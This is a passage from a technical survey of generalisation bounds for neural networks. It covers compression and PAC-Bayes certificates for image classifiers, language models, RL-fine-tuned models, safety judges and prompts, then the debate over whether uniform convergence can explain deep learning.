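Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this idea to MobileNet, an image classifier designed to be small. They set two thirds of its weights to zero and rounded the rest to a short list of shared values, which reduced the file from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB. They then added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights, because their exact values don't matter if the network still works with the noise. The noise lowered the KL divergence by the equivalent of another 102 KiB, which left 350 KiB.

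That is 2.87 million bits, or 1.99 million nats. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the KL divergence is 1.55 nats per image. The noisy network had a training error of 35%. The square-root bound would add 88 percentage points to that, giving a vacuous limit of 123%. Zhou and colleagues used a version of Catoni's bound, which is much tighter when the KL divergence is this large, and obtained 96.5%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9%, so the bound is barely non-vacuous. The pruned network's error on validation images was about 40%.

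Zhou and colleagues compressed networks with existing methods, measured the result, and used the bound only to choose the width of the noise in the prior, so the bound played almost no part in training. They calculated that a network with a 10% training error and a 30% test error would get a sharp bound if its effective size were 30 KiB. The small-kl bound on its error would then be about 32%.

They also tested whether networks that memorise are harder to compress by training a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 several times with different shares of random labels. Every version could lose half of its weights with almost no effect on training accuracy. When more weights were removed, accuracy fell faster in the versions with more random labels. A theorem in the same paper supports this by showing that a learner that overfits must, on average, return hypotheses with long codes.

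### Training in a small subspace

Zhou and colleagues compressed a network after training all its weights. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, trained far fewer numbers from the start. If the network has D weights, they choose a much smaller d and write

θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ holds the random starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and w is a list of d numbers. Training changes only w, but P spreads each change over the whole network. The decoder can regenerate θ₀ and P from a random seed, so the file only has to describe w.

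To shorten the file, Lotfi and colleagues round each entry of w to one of k values, which the network also learns. An arithmetic code then uses fewer bits for common values than for rare ones. The file length is at most about

L = d × H + k × (16 + log₂ d) + 2

where H is the average information per entry in bits. The second part stores the k values and how often each occurs. With d = 1,000, k = 7 and H = 2.5, the file has 2,684 bits. For 50,000 examples, that gives a complexity term of 0.14, whether the network has a hundred thousand weights or a hundred million.

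The table shows the bounds on the true error that Lotfi and colleagues report for priors that use none of the data. The middle column comes from the Gaussian method.

| Data set | Zhou and colleagues | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 21.7% | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 90.0% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 94.6% |
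| ImageNet | 96.5% | not reported | 93.5% |

The CIFAR-10 bound of 58.2% is well below the 74% that García-Pérez and colleagues reported three years later with Gaussian priors. Theirs was therefore not the first non-vacuous bound on that dataset, even among bounds whose priors use no data.

Lotfi and colleagues obtained error bounds of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet by training priors on part of the data. But they found, as others had, that a simple Hoeffding bound on the prior's error, computed from the remaining data, was about as tight as earlier PAC-Bayes bounds with trained priors.

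### What gradient descent chooses and what the bound chooses

Dziugaite and Roy could lower their bound by gradient descent because the KL divergence between two Gaussians changes smoothly with the weights. The file length in Lotfi and colleagues' bound doesn't change smoothly, so they use gradient descent to lower only the training loss, with d and k fixed. Rounding has no useful gradient either, so they compute the gradient as if rounding left each number unchanged.

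Increasing d or rounding more finely lets the network fit the data better but lengthens the file. The researchers train networks with several values of d and k and keep the one with the lowest bound, so they minimise the bound over a short list of settings.

The file must also record the chosen settings, because the decoder needs them. Recording one of K settings takes log₂ K bits, rounded up. With 1,000 combinations of d and k, the file grows by 10 bits, and the complexity term in the example above rises by less than 0.001. Settings that the decoder doesn't need, such as the step size or the number of passes through the data, add no bits, because the bound covers every file regardless of how the learner found it.

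### Language models: documents, tokens and scale

In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The usual loss for this task is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. This loss has no upper limit, but the bounds need one, so Lotfi and colleagues smoothed the model's predictions to keep every token's probability away from zero. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes SubLoRA, the compression method Lotfi and colleagues used, as a hybrid of subspace training and LoRA. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a large weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices with far fewer entries.

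The bound also requires independent examples. Tokens in the same document depend on each other, so the first paper counted each document as one example. A second paper that year, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, using a version of the concentration inequality that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. If documents average 1,000 tokens, this makes the complexity term about 32 times smaller for the same file, which allows much larger models. However, the guarantee is narrower, because it covers new draws of the next token after the contexts in the training text, not entirely new documents.

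*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi and colleagues, 2025) analyses models that grow together with their training text in the proportion that makes the best use of computing power. The number of weights per training token stays the same, but in larger models the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights raises the loss less, so the bound on the generalisation gap falls.

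### Reinforcement learning: coding only the update

A pretrained model can be part of the decoder, provided that its training didn't use the examples in the bound. The file then only has to describe what fine-tuning changed. Zhu, Alur and Kang used this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026) for a type of training in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance by running code the model wrote. Their base model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights.

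The researchers first trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA update. They then trained a "student", with the same base model but a much smaller update, to imitate the teacher's answers. The student's update has 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total, and each number takes one of five values. For the student trained on mathematics, encoding these numbers takes 7,642 bits. Specifying the five values takes another 80 bits, and 4 more record the number of values, which the researchers chose from ten options. The total is 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte.

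Each update has prior weight 2^(−L), and the bound applies to new problems from the same source as the 456,285 training problems. The calculation below uses δ = 0.05.

1. Convert the file length to nats: 7,726 × ln 2 = 5,355.
2. Add 22 nats for marking the end of the file and for the confidence parameter, which makes 5,377.
3. Divide by twice the number of problems and take the square root. The result is 0.077.
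4. Multiply by 1 + 1/√64 to get 0.086. The model chooses its tokens at random, so its accuracy on each problem is an estimate from 64 attempts.
5. Add 0.022, because the researchers measured accuracy on a random 4,096 of the problems instead of all of them.

The total is 0.109, so the student's true accuracy is at most 10.9 percentage points below its measured accuracy. Step 4 depends on treating the random numbers used to generate each answer as part of the data, which makes the answer a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the weights.

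Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the certified accuracies were 6 to 11 percentage points below the students' measured accuracies and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. For database queries, a version of the calculation based on the training reward certified an accuracy of 56%, compared with measured accuracies of 64% for the student and 4% for the base model.

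Zhu and colleagues used the bound to choose the number of levels, but not to guide the reinforcement learning or the imitation. They present this separation as an advantage because only the student's file counts towards the bound, so the teacher can use as many parameters as it needs to find good solutions. However, the bound doesn't cover the teacher, and the students kept only 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy.

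A test-set bound would have been tighter here. Each training run used at most 12,800 of the 456,285 mathematics problems (200 steps of 64 problems), so most of the problems in the bound were available as test data. With 4,096 unused problems, Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis gives a lower limit 1.9 percentage points below the measured accuracy, while the compression bound's limit is 10.9 points below.

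### Judges: files of about a hundred bits

Labelled data are scarcer for safety judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's response is safe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026), Lamb, Torr and Rudner fine-tuned five existing judges on four sets of labelled prompts and responses. As in the reinforcement learning work, the prior weights each update according to its code length, and the decoder includes the original judge.

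The smallest updates have one adjustable number per layer. At 2 bits each, these numbers take 64 bits for a judge with 32 layers. The usual way of rounding also stores a 16-bit scale for each layer, which adds 512 bits. Lamb and colleagues' method, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole network, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

The table gives their results for Qwen3Guard 8B, a judge with eight billion weights, at 95% confidence. The last column shows the lowest test error among several ordinary LoRA updates, all of which had vacuous bounds.

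| Data set | Examples | Certificate | Test error | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26.5% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8% | 15.1% | 11.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9% | 16.2% | 14.1% |

On BeaverTails, the certificate is less than a percentage point above the test error. The judge with the certificate is still 2 to 6 points less accurate than the other on all four data sets.

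The researchers trained with ordinary fine-tuning, then used the bound to choose the size of the update and the number of bits per number. Making this choice after training added at most 5 bits to the description length. The average certificate was lower with 2 bits per number than with 4 on the two small data sets, but 4 bits gave the lower average on the two large ones. With more examples, each extra bit raises the bound less, and the errors from coarse rounding matter more.

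For the smallest Llama Guard judge, Lamb and colleagues compared choosing by the bound with choosing by the lowest error on a held-out tenth of the data. The average test error was 21.7% with the bound and 20.9% with the held-out data. The difference was larger on Egida, where the errors were 20.4% and 16.8%.

They also compared the certificates with test-set bounds, using different shares of held-out data. On Egida, the certificates were up to 27 points lower when the held-out share was very small. But 1% of Egida is only eight examples, so a test-set bound is unlikely to be tight there. With about 10% held out, the test-set bounds were lower on both small data sets. On Aegis, holding out 1% was enough to make them lower. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound stayed within 3 points of each other.

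### Prompts: a search guided by the bound

A prompt can adapt a language model without changing its weights. The hypothesis is then the text of the prompt, and a language model can serve as the prior because it assigns a probability to every text. The KL divergence for a chosen prompt is minus the logarithm of its probability under this prior. Akinwande and colleagues proposed this in 2023 and obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the test error on large image data sets.

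In October 2025, Madras, Safyan and Zhang tried this in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* with only 150 to 300 online comments, which the model had to classify as hate speech or not. To get a better prior, they computed the probability of each prompt after a short text introducing it as a prompt for detecting hate speech. This makes sensible prompts much more probable.

In this case the bound did guide the learning. A search program edited the prompt over 200 steps to lower the bound, without using gradients. It found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which has a KL divergence of 17.4 nats. The training error was 13.1%, the test error 11.2%, and the certificate 46.8% at 90% confidence, slightly better than the 50% error of random guessing. When the program searched for accuracy alone, it found a much longer prompt with a KL divergence of 83 nats. It had a lower training error, 8.7%, but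 a higher test error, 14.1%, and a vacuous bound.

The result suggests that minimising the bound reduced overfitting, but Madras and colleagues caution that the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap. The bound is loose partly because of the formula they used. For the same prompt, the small-kl bound gives between 30% and 38%, depending on the number of examples, which is between 150 and 300. The guarantee is also incomplete, because the search program tested promising prompts on more comments than poor ones. The sample size therefore depended on the results, and strictly speaking δ must be divided among the possible sizes.

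### Certifying the original network through a surrogate

Apart from prompts, all these certificates concern a compressed model, which is usually less accurate than the model people would otherwise use. In February 2026, Bazinet and colleagues proposed a way to certify an ordinary network f without altering it. They train a second, compressible network h, called a surrogate, and compare the two networks' predictions on new examples. Since f can be wrong only where h is wrong or the two disagree,

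true(f) ≤ true(h) + P[ f and h disagree ]

A compression bound limits the first term and a binomial test-set bound limits the second. Comparing predictions doesn't require labels, so the additional data are easy to collect.

For the surrogate, they trained a network on 20% of the MNIST training data, or 50% of the CIFAR-10 training data, and then fitted a small compressed update to other examples. The prior weights each update by its code length, and the compression bound uses only the examples they fitted the update to.

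| Data set | Test error, surrogate | Certificate, surrogate | Test error, original | Certificate, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.0% | 20.2% | 5.8% | 35.1% |

The original network is more accurate than its surrogate but has a higher certified error bound. This is partly unavoidable, because their error rates on CIFAR-10 differ by 9 percentage points, so they must disagree on at least 9% of images. Even with unlimited data, the method couldn't certify an error below about 24% for the original network using this surrogate.

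The bound did not affect the original network, but it determined the size of the surrogate's update. On CIFAR-10, the bound was lowest for updates of about 30 bytes, which barely improved on the pretrained network. As with trained Gaussian priors, nearly all the learning happened before the bound applied. Bazinet and colleagues also certified the original networks through surrogates trained on a random part of the data, using the rest as a test set. This gave lower limits than compression did, 1.8% on MNIST and 17.4% on CIFAR-10.

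In another experiment, they trained the surrogate to imitate the original on the same unlabelled examples that they used to measure the disagreement. The code length must then appear in both terms of the bound, because the learner used both sets of data to choose the surrogate. With GPT-2 as the original and product reviews as the data, the certified loss was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.18, although the measured loss was 0.010.

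### The same source, and a base model that hasn't seen the data

Each certificate applies only to new data from the same source as its sample. For a judge, Lamb and colleagues define the source as the prompts people send, the model that answers them, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) and its method of choosing tokens. If any of these changes, the certificate no longer applies, and computing a new one requires labelled examples from the new source. Zhu and colleagues likewise need new labelled problems to certify a student in a different field. The code length then drops out of the bound, because the new problems serve as a test set.

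The decoder must also be independent of the sample, which is hard to check when it contains a pretrained language model. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that their benchmarks were in the judges' training data. In the reinforcement learning work, the mathematics problems come from a collection published in 2024, and the base model came out in February 2026. If the base model had trained on some of those problems, the prior would depend on the sample and the theorem would no longer apply. Holding out some of them as a test set wouldn't help, since the base model could have seen those too. A valid certificate would then need problems the base model had never seen.

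## 2019 onward: the dispute over uniform convergence in deep learning

Most of the certificates for neural networks apply to noisy or compressed versions, not to the networks that ordinary training produces. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued that uniform convergence bounds may never explain why these networks generalise, however much researchers refine them.

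### Bounds that rise with more data

The random-label experiment had shown that a bound for the whole class of networks is useless, so researchers built bounds from the size of the trained weights. Many of these bounds use the distance between the initial and trained weights and the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input.

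Nagarajan and Kolter measured both quantities for a five-layer network on MNIST, using training sets of different sizes. They stopped training once the network classified 99% of its training images correctly by a margin of at least 10. The distance grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but two well-known bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as many training images would cut the test error by about 63% and raise the bounds nearly fivefold.

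Even the VC bound, which is far too loose here, falls as the number of training examples n grows. The rise in the other bounds came from runs that updated the weights after every image, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the rise is not a general law. But looseness by a constant factor can't explain why a bound rises when it should fall, so Nagarajan and Kolter suspected the method of proof.

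### The smallest possible class

A uniform bound may be loose only because the class contains hypotheses that the algorithm never returns. To rule out this explanation, Nagarajan and Kolter defined the tightest uniform bound one could get by shrinking the class.

1. Discard some samples, with a total probability of at most δ, and call the rest typical.
2. Let the class consist of the hypotheses that the algorithm returns on typical samples, and nothing else.
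3. Find the largest difference between true(h) and train(h), in either direction, over every hypothesis in this class and every typical sample.
4. Choose the discarded samples so that this difference is as small as possible.

The hypotheses in this class may all have very low true errors. But step 3 compares each of them with every typical sample, including samples the algorithm didn't train it on.

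### A linear classifier that defeats the bound

Suppose each input has a signal part with few coordinates and a noise part with many. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of norm 1/√n, so the signal determines the label. The noise is D independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 32/D, and is independent of the label.

The learner starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example. Each step adds the input, multiplied by its label y, to the weights. After n examples, the weights on the signal are 2nu, and the weights on the noise are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The table shows the classifier's output for n = 10,000 and D = 10 million, where a positive value means the classification is correct.

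| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 | almost always right |
| Training input | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 | right |
| Training input with its noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 | wrong |

A new input's noise is unrelated to the weights, so it outweighs the signal only about 0.004% of the time. A training input's noise is part of the weights, so it pushes the output 32 further in the right direction. If we reverse the sign of that noise, it pushes the output just as far in the wrong direction, and the classifier gets all 10,000 altered inputs wrong.

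Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as probable as the original. If at most 5% of samples are discarded, at least 90% of samples are kept along with their reversed copies. For almost any of these, the learned classifier has a true error of about 0.004% but misclassifies every point in the reversed copy. Even the tightest uniform bound is therefore above 99.9%.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained in the ordinary way. The network classified points in 1,000 dimensions by which of two spheres they lay on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.1. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were about 60,000 of them. Yet its test error was low and fell with more training data.

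The argument did not apply when the outer radius was 2, because the network then classified the moved points correctly. The results also do not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) therefore overstates the result by describing it as a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this only for particular examples. They conjectured that trained networks in general have a simple overall boundary with many tiny, sample-specific irregularities.

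### Why a varying complexity term is not enough

Nagarajan and Kolter call a bound uniform if it holds for all hypotheses at once, even if its complexity term varies between them, so their argument also covers many non-uniform bounds. It applies if the complexity term C(h) depends on the hypothesis but not on the sample, and limits the gap between training and test error in both directions. On the reversed sample, the learned classifier's training and test error differ by almost 1, so C(h) must be almost 1. Because C(h) doesn't depend on the sample, it is also almost 1 on the original sample, where the classifier makes no mistakes.

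The Occam bound has a term of this kind. Hoeffding's inequality holds in both directions, and covering both only changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ). If we store each of the classifier's weights in 32 bits, the Occam bound applies to the classifier but must be vacuous, whatever prior the designer chose.

The small-kl bound doesn't help either. For the learned classifier on the reversed sample, kl(1‖0.00004) is about 10, so the right side of the bound must be at least 10. The training error on the original sample is zero, so the bound's upper limit on the true error is at least 1 − e^(−10), or more than 99.99%.

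PAC-Bayes bounds usually cover a stochastic predictor. To transfer the guarantee to the network without noise, researchers often add the changes that noise causes in the training and true errors. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that such a bound can't be much lower than e^(−3/2), or 0.22, times the tightest uniform bound. They describe the resulting guarantees as nearly vacuous, but this theorem alone would allow an error bound of about 22%, which is far from vacuous but also far above 0.004%.

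This is consistent with the generalisation bounds proved for noisy or compressed networks. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that noise and compression may make good bounds possible by suppressing the sample-specific part of the weights.

### The direction that matters

The reversed sample defeats the bound because the classifier does worse on it than on new data. A guarantee on the true error only has to rule out the opposite case, where the classifier does better on the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result doesn't apply to purely one-sided bounds, but add that existing techniques bound both directions and that they know of no easy way to change this.

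Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that no example of this type could rule out one-sided bounds. If a learner nearly always returns a hypothesis with low true error, we can define the class as all such hypotheses. True error minus training error is never larger than the true error, so this class has a small one-sided uniform bound. But we have to know that the learner does well before we can define the class, so the bound doesn't explain why it does well. Whether anyone can prove a useful one-sided bound without assuming this in advance is an open question.

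### Replacing the network with a simpler one

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the learned hypothesis in such examples. They apply it instead to a surrogate q, a simpler predictor that behaves much like the learned hypothesis h. The gap of h is the sum of three differences:

true(h) − train(h) = [ true(h) − true(q) ] + [ true(q) − train(q) ] + [ train(q) − train(h) ]

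A uniform bound over all possible surrogates limits the middle difference. The other two differences compare h with q and must be bounded separately.

In the linear example, the obvious surrogate keeps the weights on the signal and sets the weights on the noise to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this surrogate and objected that a bound on it doesn't fully explain why the original classifier works. This is true of the bound alone, but the rest of the explanation is that the noise in a new input rarely outweighs the signal, which one can prove without uniform convergence.

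Negrea and colleagues work through a similar example, in which inputs are bit strings and the label depends on whether most of the bits are ones. The learner returns the correct rule, except that it mislabels the exact opposite of every training string. With strings of 40 bits and 10,000 examples, its true error is at most about one in 100 million, yet it mislabels every string in the sample of opposites. The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training string and fills them in at random for each prediction. Their bound on the learner's expected gap is 7% for k = 20 and 0.005% for k = 30.

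The surrogate should keep some information about the sample. If it keeps none, its own uniform bound is trivial, but the whole problem becomes bounding the other differences. This example only illustrates the method. It doesn't need a surrogate, because the learner can be wrong on at most 10,000 of about a trillion strings.

Negrea and colleagues' other example is linear regression with noisy labels. The surrogate fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels, so it exists only in the proof. After correcting an error in an early version, they obtained a bound that essentially matches the one Bartlett and colleagues had already proved in another way. The surrogate therefore makes uniform convergence part of the explanation, but it hasn't produced a stronger guarantee here. Bazinet and colleagues used a related approach to compute certificates in 2026, but they measured how often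 the two networks disagree instead of proving a limit on it.

### Comparing a hypothesis only with samples it fits

Zhou and colleagues keep the original predictor but change which samples count. They also study linear regression, with a fixed number of useful measurements, a very large number of "junk" measurements and label noise of variance σ². The learner returns the shortest weight vector that fits every training label exactly, including the noise, but its expected squared error on new data still approaches σ², the lowest possible value.

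They first confirm that the usual bounds fail. Over all weight vectors no longer than the learned one, the largest gap grows without limit as n increases. Even over only the learner's typical outputs, it is at least 3σ², but a bound would have to approach σ² to show that the learner does as well as possible. The bounds fail again because of a reversed sample, in which the junk measurements change sign. A predictor that fits noise through those measurements then predicts the opposite noise, so each error is twice the noise and the mean squared error is 4σ².

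However, this predictor has a large training error on the reversed sample, and a guarantee need not cover predictors that fit their sample badly. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider only weight vectors that fit the sample perfectly and are at most α times as long as the shortest one that does. Neither condition is enough alone. With both, the largest expected error in the set approaches α²σ². If the weights can be up to 10% longer than the shortest, the limit is 1.21σ², and for the shortest it is σ², as required.

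This set changes with the sample, so it lies outside Nagarajan and Kolter's definition. The idea has a precedent in the 1989 theorem of Blumer and colleagues, which also covers only hypotheses with no training errors. Zhou and colleagues' result shows that a bound holding for many hypotheses at once can explain a learner that fits noise. But they proved it only for Gaussian data in the limit of infinitely many junk measurements. The general bound available to them had a factor of 200,000 log³(n) where they needed exactly 1.

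Their result is compatible with Nagarajan and Kolter's. A two-sided bound can fail badly for a good learner even if its complexity term varies between hypotheses. A term that also depends on the sample can avoid this failure because it can be small on the sample that a hypothesis fits and large on the reversed sample.

### A simple problem that PAC-Bayes can't handle

Livni and Moran found a different kind of limit in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020). Their learning problem is the threshold rule on a single email score, which has VC dimension 1. Fewer than 50 examples are enough to get the true error below 25% with 99% confidence.

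Suppose the scores are whole numbers from 1 to N, all equally likely, and the true cut-off is in the middle. The learner sees 50 emails and puts its cut-off at the lowest score among the spam. It misclassifies only emails with scores between the true cut-off and its own. There is about a 5% chance that none of the 50 emails falls in the 5.8% of scores just above the true cut-off, so the true error is at most 5.8% with 95% confidence, for any N.

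A PAC-Bayes bound for this learner gets worse as N grows. The prior has to give weight to the exact cut-off that the learner will choose, which could be any of many values. Even with the best prior, the KL divergence averages about 1 + ln(N/50). For 64-bit scores that is 41 nats, and the small-kl bound is 61%. For 1,000-bit scores it is about 690 nats, and the bound is vacuous.

VC theory avoids this because it counts labellings of the sample instead of cut-offs. A prior fixed in advance can't do the same, because nobody knows yet where the training scores will fall.

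Rounding would solve the problem if the designer knew the distribution of scores. With 40 cut-offs at suitable intervals and equal prior weights, the KL divergence is at most ln 40, or about 3.7 nats. Livni and Moran note that this works for any single known distribution, so a hard distribution has to be chosen for a particular learner. They proved that for any learner that sees n examples and any number K, there is a distribution of scores, with labels from a threshold rule, such that with probability at least 1/16 either the KL divergence exceeds K or the true error exceeds 25%. This holds for every prior, even one designed with full knowledge of the distribution and the rule.

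The proof uses Ramsey theory, which shows that any sufficiently large structure contains regular patterns. Among enough possible scores, there is always a large subset on which the learner's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the scores, not their values. If the data come from this subset, the predictions must switch from "legitimate" to "spam" at some point, and that point must move with the training scores. The posterior moves with it, and no single prior is close to every posterior that can result.

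The published NeurIPS review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) includes the objection that the paper analyses a bound far from the tightest. The authors replied that even Seeger's small-kl bound can fail. Their reply seems right, because the theorem shows that the KL divergence itself can be made arbitrarily large, and every standard PAC-Bayes bound becomes vacuous when that happens.

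The result places little practical restriction on the most cleverly designed learning algorithms. It implies that the sample size needed for a useful PAC-Bayes bound must grow at least as fast as log*(N), the number of times one must take a logarithm to reduce N to 1. That number is only 5 even for N = 2^65,536.

The theorem also does not rule out two approaches. The first trains the prior on half of the sample and keeps the resulting rule, so the KL divergence is zero and the other half serves as a test set. The second lets the prior depend on the inputs of both the real sample and an imaginary second sample, as in Catoni's VC-type bounds. Threshold rules label 100 points in at most 101 ways, so the KL divergence is at most about 4.6 nats. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) uses priors of the second kind to obtain useful bounds for VC classes in general.

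### Do complexity measures track true error?

A bound can be far too high and still rank networks correctly, which would make its complexity term useful for choosing between them. But a valid bound can also be lowest for the wrong network, so its ranking has to be tested empirically. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They systematically varied the training settings and checked whether each measure rose and fell with the generalisation gap. Some measures failed surprisingly, while others looked promising.

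Jiang and colleagues summarised each measure by its average performance. Dziugaite and colleagues objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that an average can hide complete failures. A measure that explains generalisation should work whichever setting one changes, such as the width of the network or the number of training images. They examined 24 measures in 1.6 million comparisons, checking each time whether the measure moved in the same direction as the generalisation gap. Each measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always moved the wrong way.

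Most of the measures predicted the effect of changing the number of training images. This finding and the finding that some bounds rose with more data can both be correct, because that rise was strongest with small batches. *Position* (2025) continues the criticism, arguing that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

Gastpar and colleagues proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) that in the overparameterised setting, where a learner can fit far more labellings than the sample can distinguish, no bound computed from the sample and the hypothesis is close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution.

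The university birthday example shows why. The true assignment of "even" and "odd" to the 2n students is drawn at random. One algorithm happens always to return this assignment, so its true error is zero. Another memorises the n labels it sees and guesses the rest at random, so its expected true error is at least 25%. The bound is computed from the n correctly labelled students and the assignment the algorithm returns, which is random but agrees with those labels. These inputs have the same distribution for both algorithms, so the bound does too. If it is high enough for the second algorithm, it is about 25 percentage points too high for the first.

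The theorem allows a bound to be tight for some algorithms and distributions if it is loose for others. A PAC-Bayes bound makes this trade-off through its prior, whose weights must sum to one, so giving more weight to some hypotheses leaves less for the rest. A test-set bound avoids the trade-off because its examples weren't used to choose the hypothesis and would quickly reveal the guesses. The failures in the experiments therefore don't rule out any particular measure, but they mean its supporters have to say which data and algorithms they expect it to work for.

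### Is a soft preference for simplicity enough?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), argues that PAC-Bayes bounds and bounds for countable classes, such as the Occam bound, already describe how deep networks generalise. In his view, a learner should use a very flexible class with a soft preference for simple hypotheses, instead of excluding complex ones. An example is a high-degree polynomial with heavier penalties on the higher powers. It can fit random labels, but when a simple curve fits the data, the penalties favour that curve. On this view, a network that fits both true and random labels is no more mysterious than this polynomial.

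The compression certificates support him, since they show that networks with millions or billions of weights can have short descriptions and low training errors. But the explanation does not extend to the linear example. The learned classifier there contains the noise of 10,000 examples, so it has no short description, and its Occam bound is vacuous although it predicts almost perfectly. This kind of theory can describe the simpler classifier without the noise weights, but applying it to the trained classifier also requires showing that removing those weights hardly matters on new data.

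Ebtekar and colleagues also caution that a soft preference protects against overfitting only if it suits the problem. They think it is still unclear, after much investigation, whether explanations based on small gaps apply to practical networks at all. They cite Nagarajan and Kolter, Jiang and colleagues, and Gastpar and colleagues as negative evidence, and the non-vacuous certificates as positive evidence.

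### Bounds over the region that training visits

Another line of work covers only the networks that training passes through on a given sample. Nagarajan and Kolter's class is fixed before the sample arrives, so it contains the hypotheses learned from every typical sample. A region that depends on the sample contains only hypotheses that came from that sample, so the reversed copy no longer causes trouble. Leroux and colleagues show that most of these bounds have roughly the same form. For all the networks w in the visited region at once,

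true(w) − train(w) ≲ √( ( complexity of the region + information about the sample + ln(1/δ) ) / n )

where ≲ means "at most, up to constant factors". The first term describes the shape of the region. It may be the number of small balls needed to cover the region, its fractal dimension, or a quantity based on the shortest set of lines connecting the visited points. These are small if training lingers in a few places.

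The second term measures how much the region reveals about the sample, and the bound needs it because the class depends on the data. Leroux and colleagues call this term essentially intractable for the methods people use to train deep networks. In the linear example it is infinite, because the sample determines the learned weights exactly.

In 2026 Tuci and colleagues replaced this term with a stability assumption, meaning that changing one training example changes the losses in the visited region by at most β on average. Their bounds limit only the gap averaged over samples, and shrink with the cube root of β. With β = 1/n and losses between 0 and 1, one of these bounds is at least 0.10 for n = 60,000 training examples, even if the region is a single point.

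All the networks in the region share one complexity term, so a learner can't lower it by choosing among them, just as with a VC bound. Lowering it requires changing how training moves through the space of weights.

### A complexity term for each trained network

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give every trained network its own complexity term. They begin with a generalisation of the Occam bound that also covers real-valued weights. Instead of the prior weight of a single hypothesis, they use the prior weight π(B) of a ball B of radius ε around it, which contains the hypotheses with similar gaps. Apart from constants and a small term for the confidence parameter, the bound on the gap is

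ε + √( ln(1/π(B)) / n )

with the best ε for each hypothesis. A larger ball has more prior weight but represents the hypothesis less exactly. As in a PAC-Bayes bound with noise, a hypothesis surrounded by similar ones has a small term, but here the guarantee covers the hypothesis itself.

For fully connected networks, Li and Xu turn this into a formula based on features, the outputs of each layer on the training examples. Up to constants, logarithmic factors and some simplification, every setting of the weights satisfies

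test loss − training loss ≲ √( (1/n) × Σ (width in + width out) × effective dimension )

where the sum runs over the layers. The effective dimension is the number of directions in which a layer's incoming features vary substantially. If a layer receives 1,000 features but they nearly all lie along five directions, its effective dimension is about five.

A network with 1,000 inputs and three layers of 1,000 units has three million weights. If the effective dimension is 10 throughout, the sum is 60,000. For 60,000 examples, the size of MNIST, the square root is then 1, so the bound is vacuous even before constants are included. If the effective dimension is 1, the square root is 0.32. The formula can improve greatly on counting weights, but it gives useful figures only if training compresses the features severely. Li and Xu report that training often does this. In their experiments, the complexity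 term fell as networks grew, and most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension close to zero.

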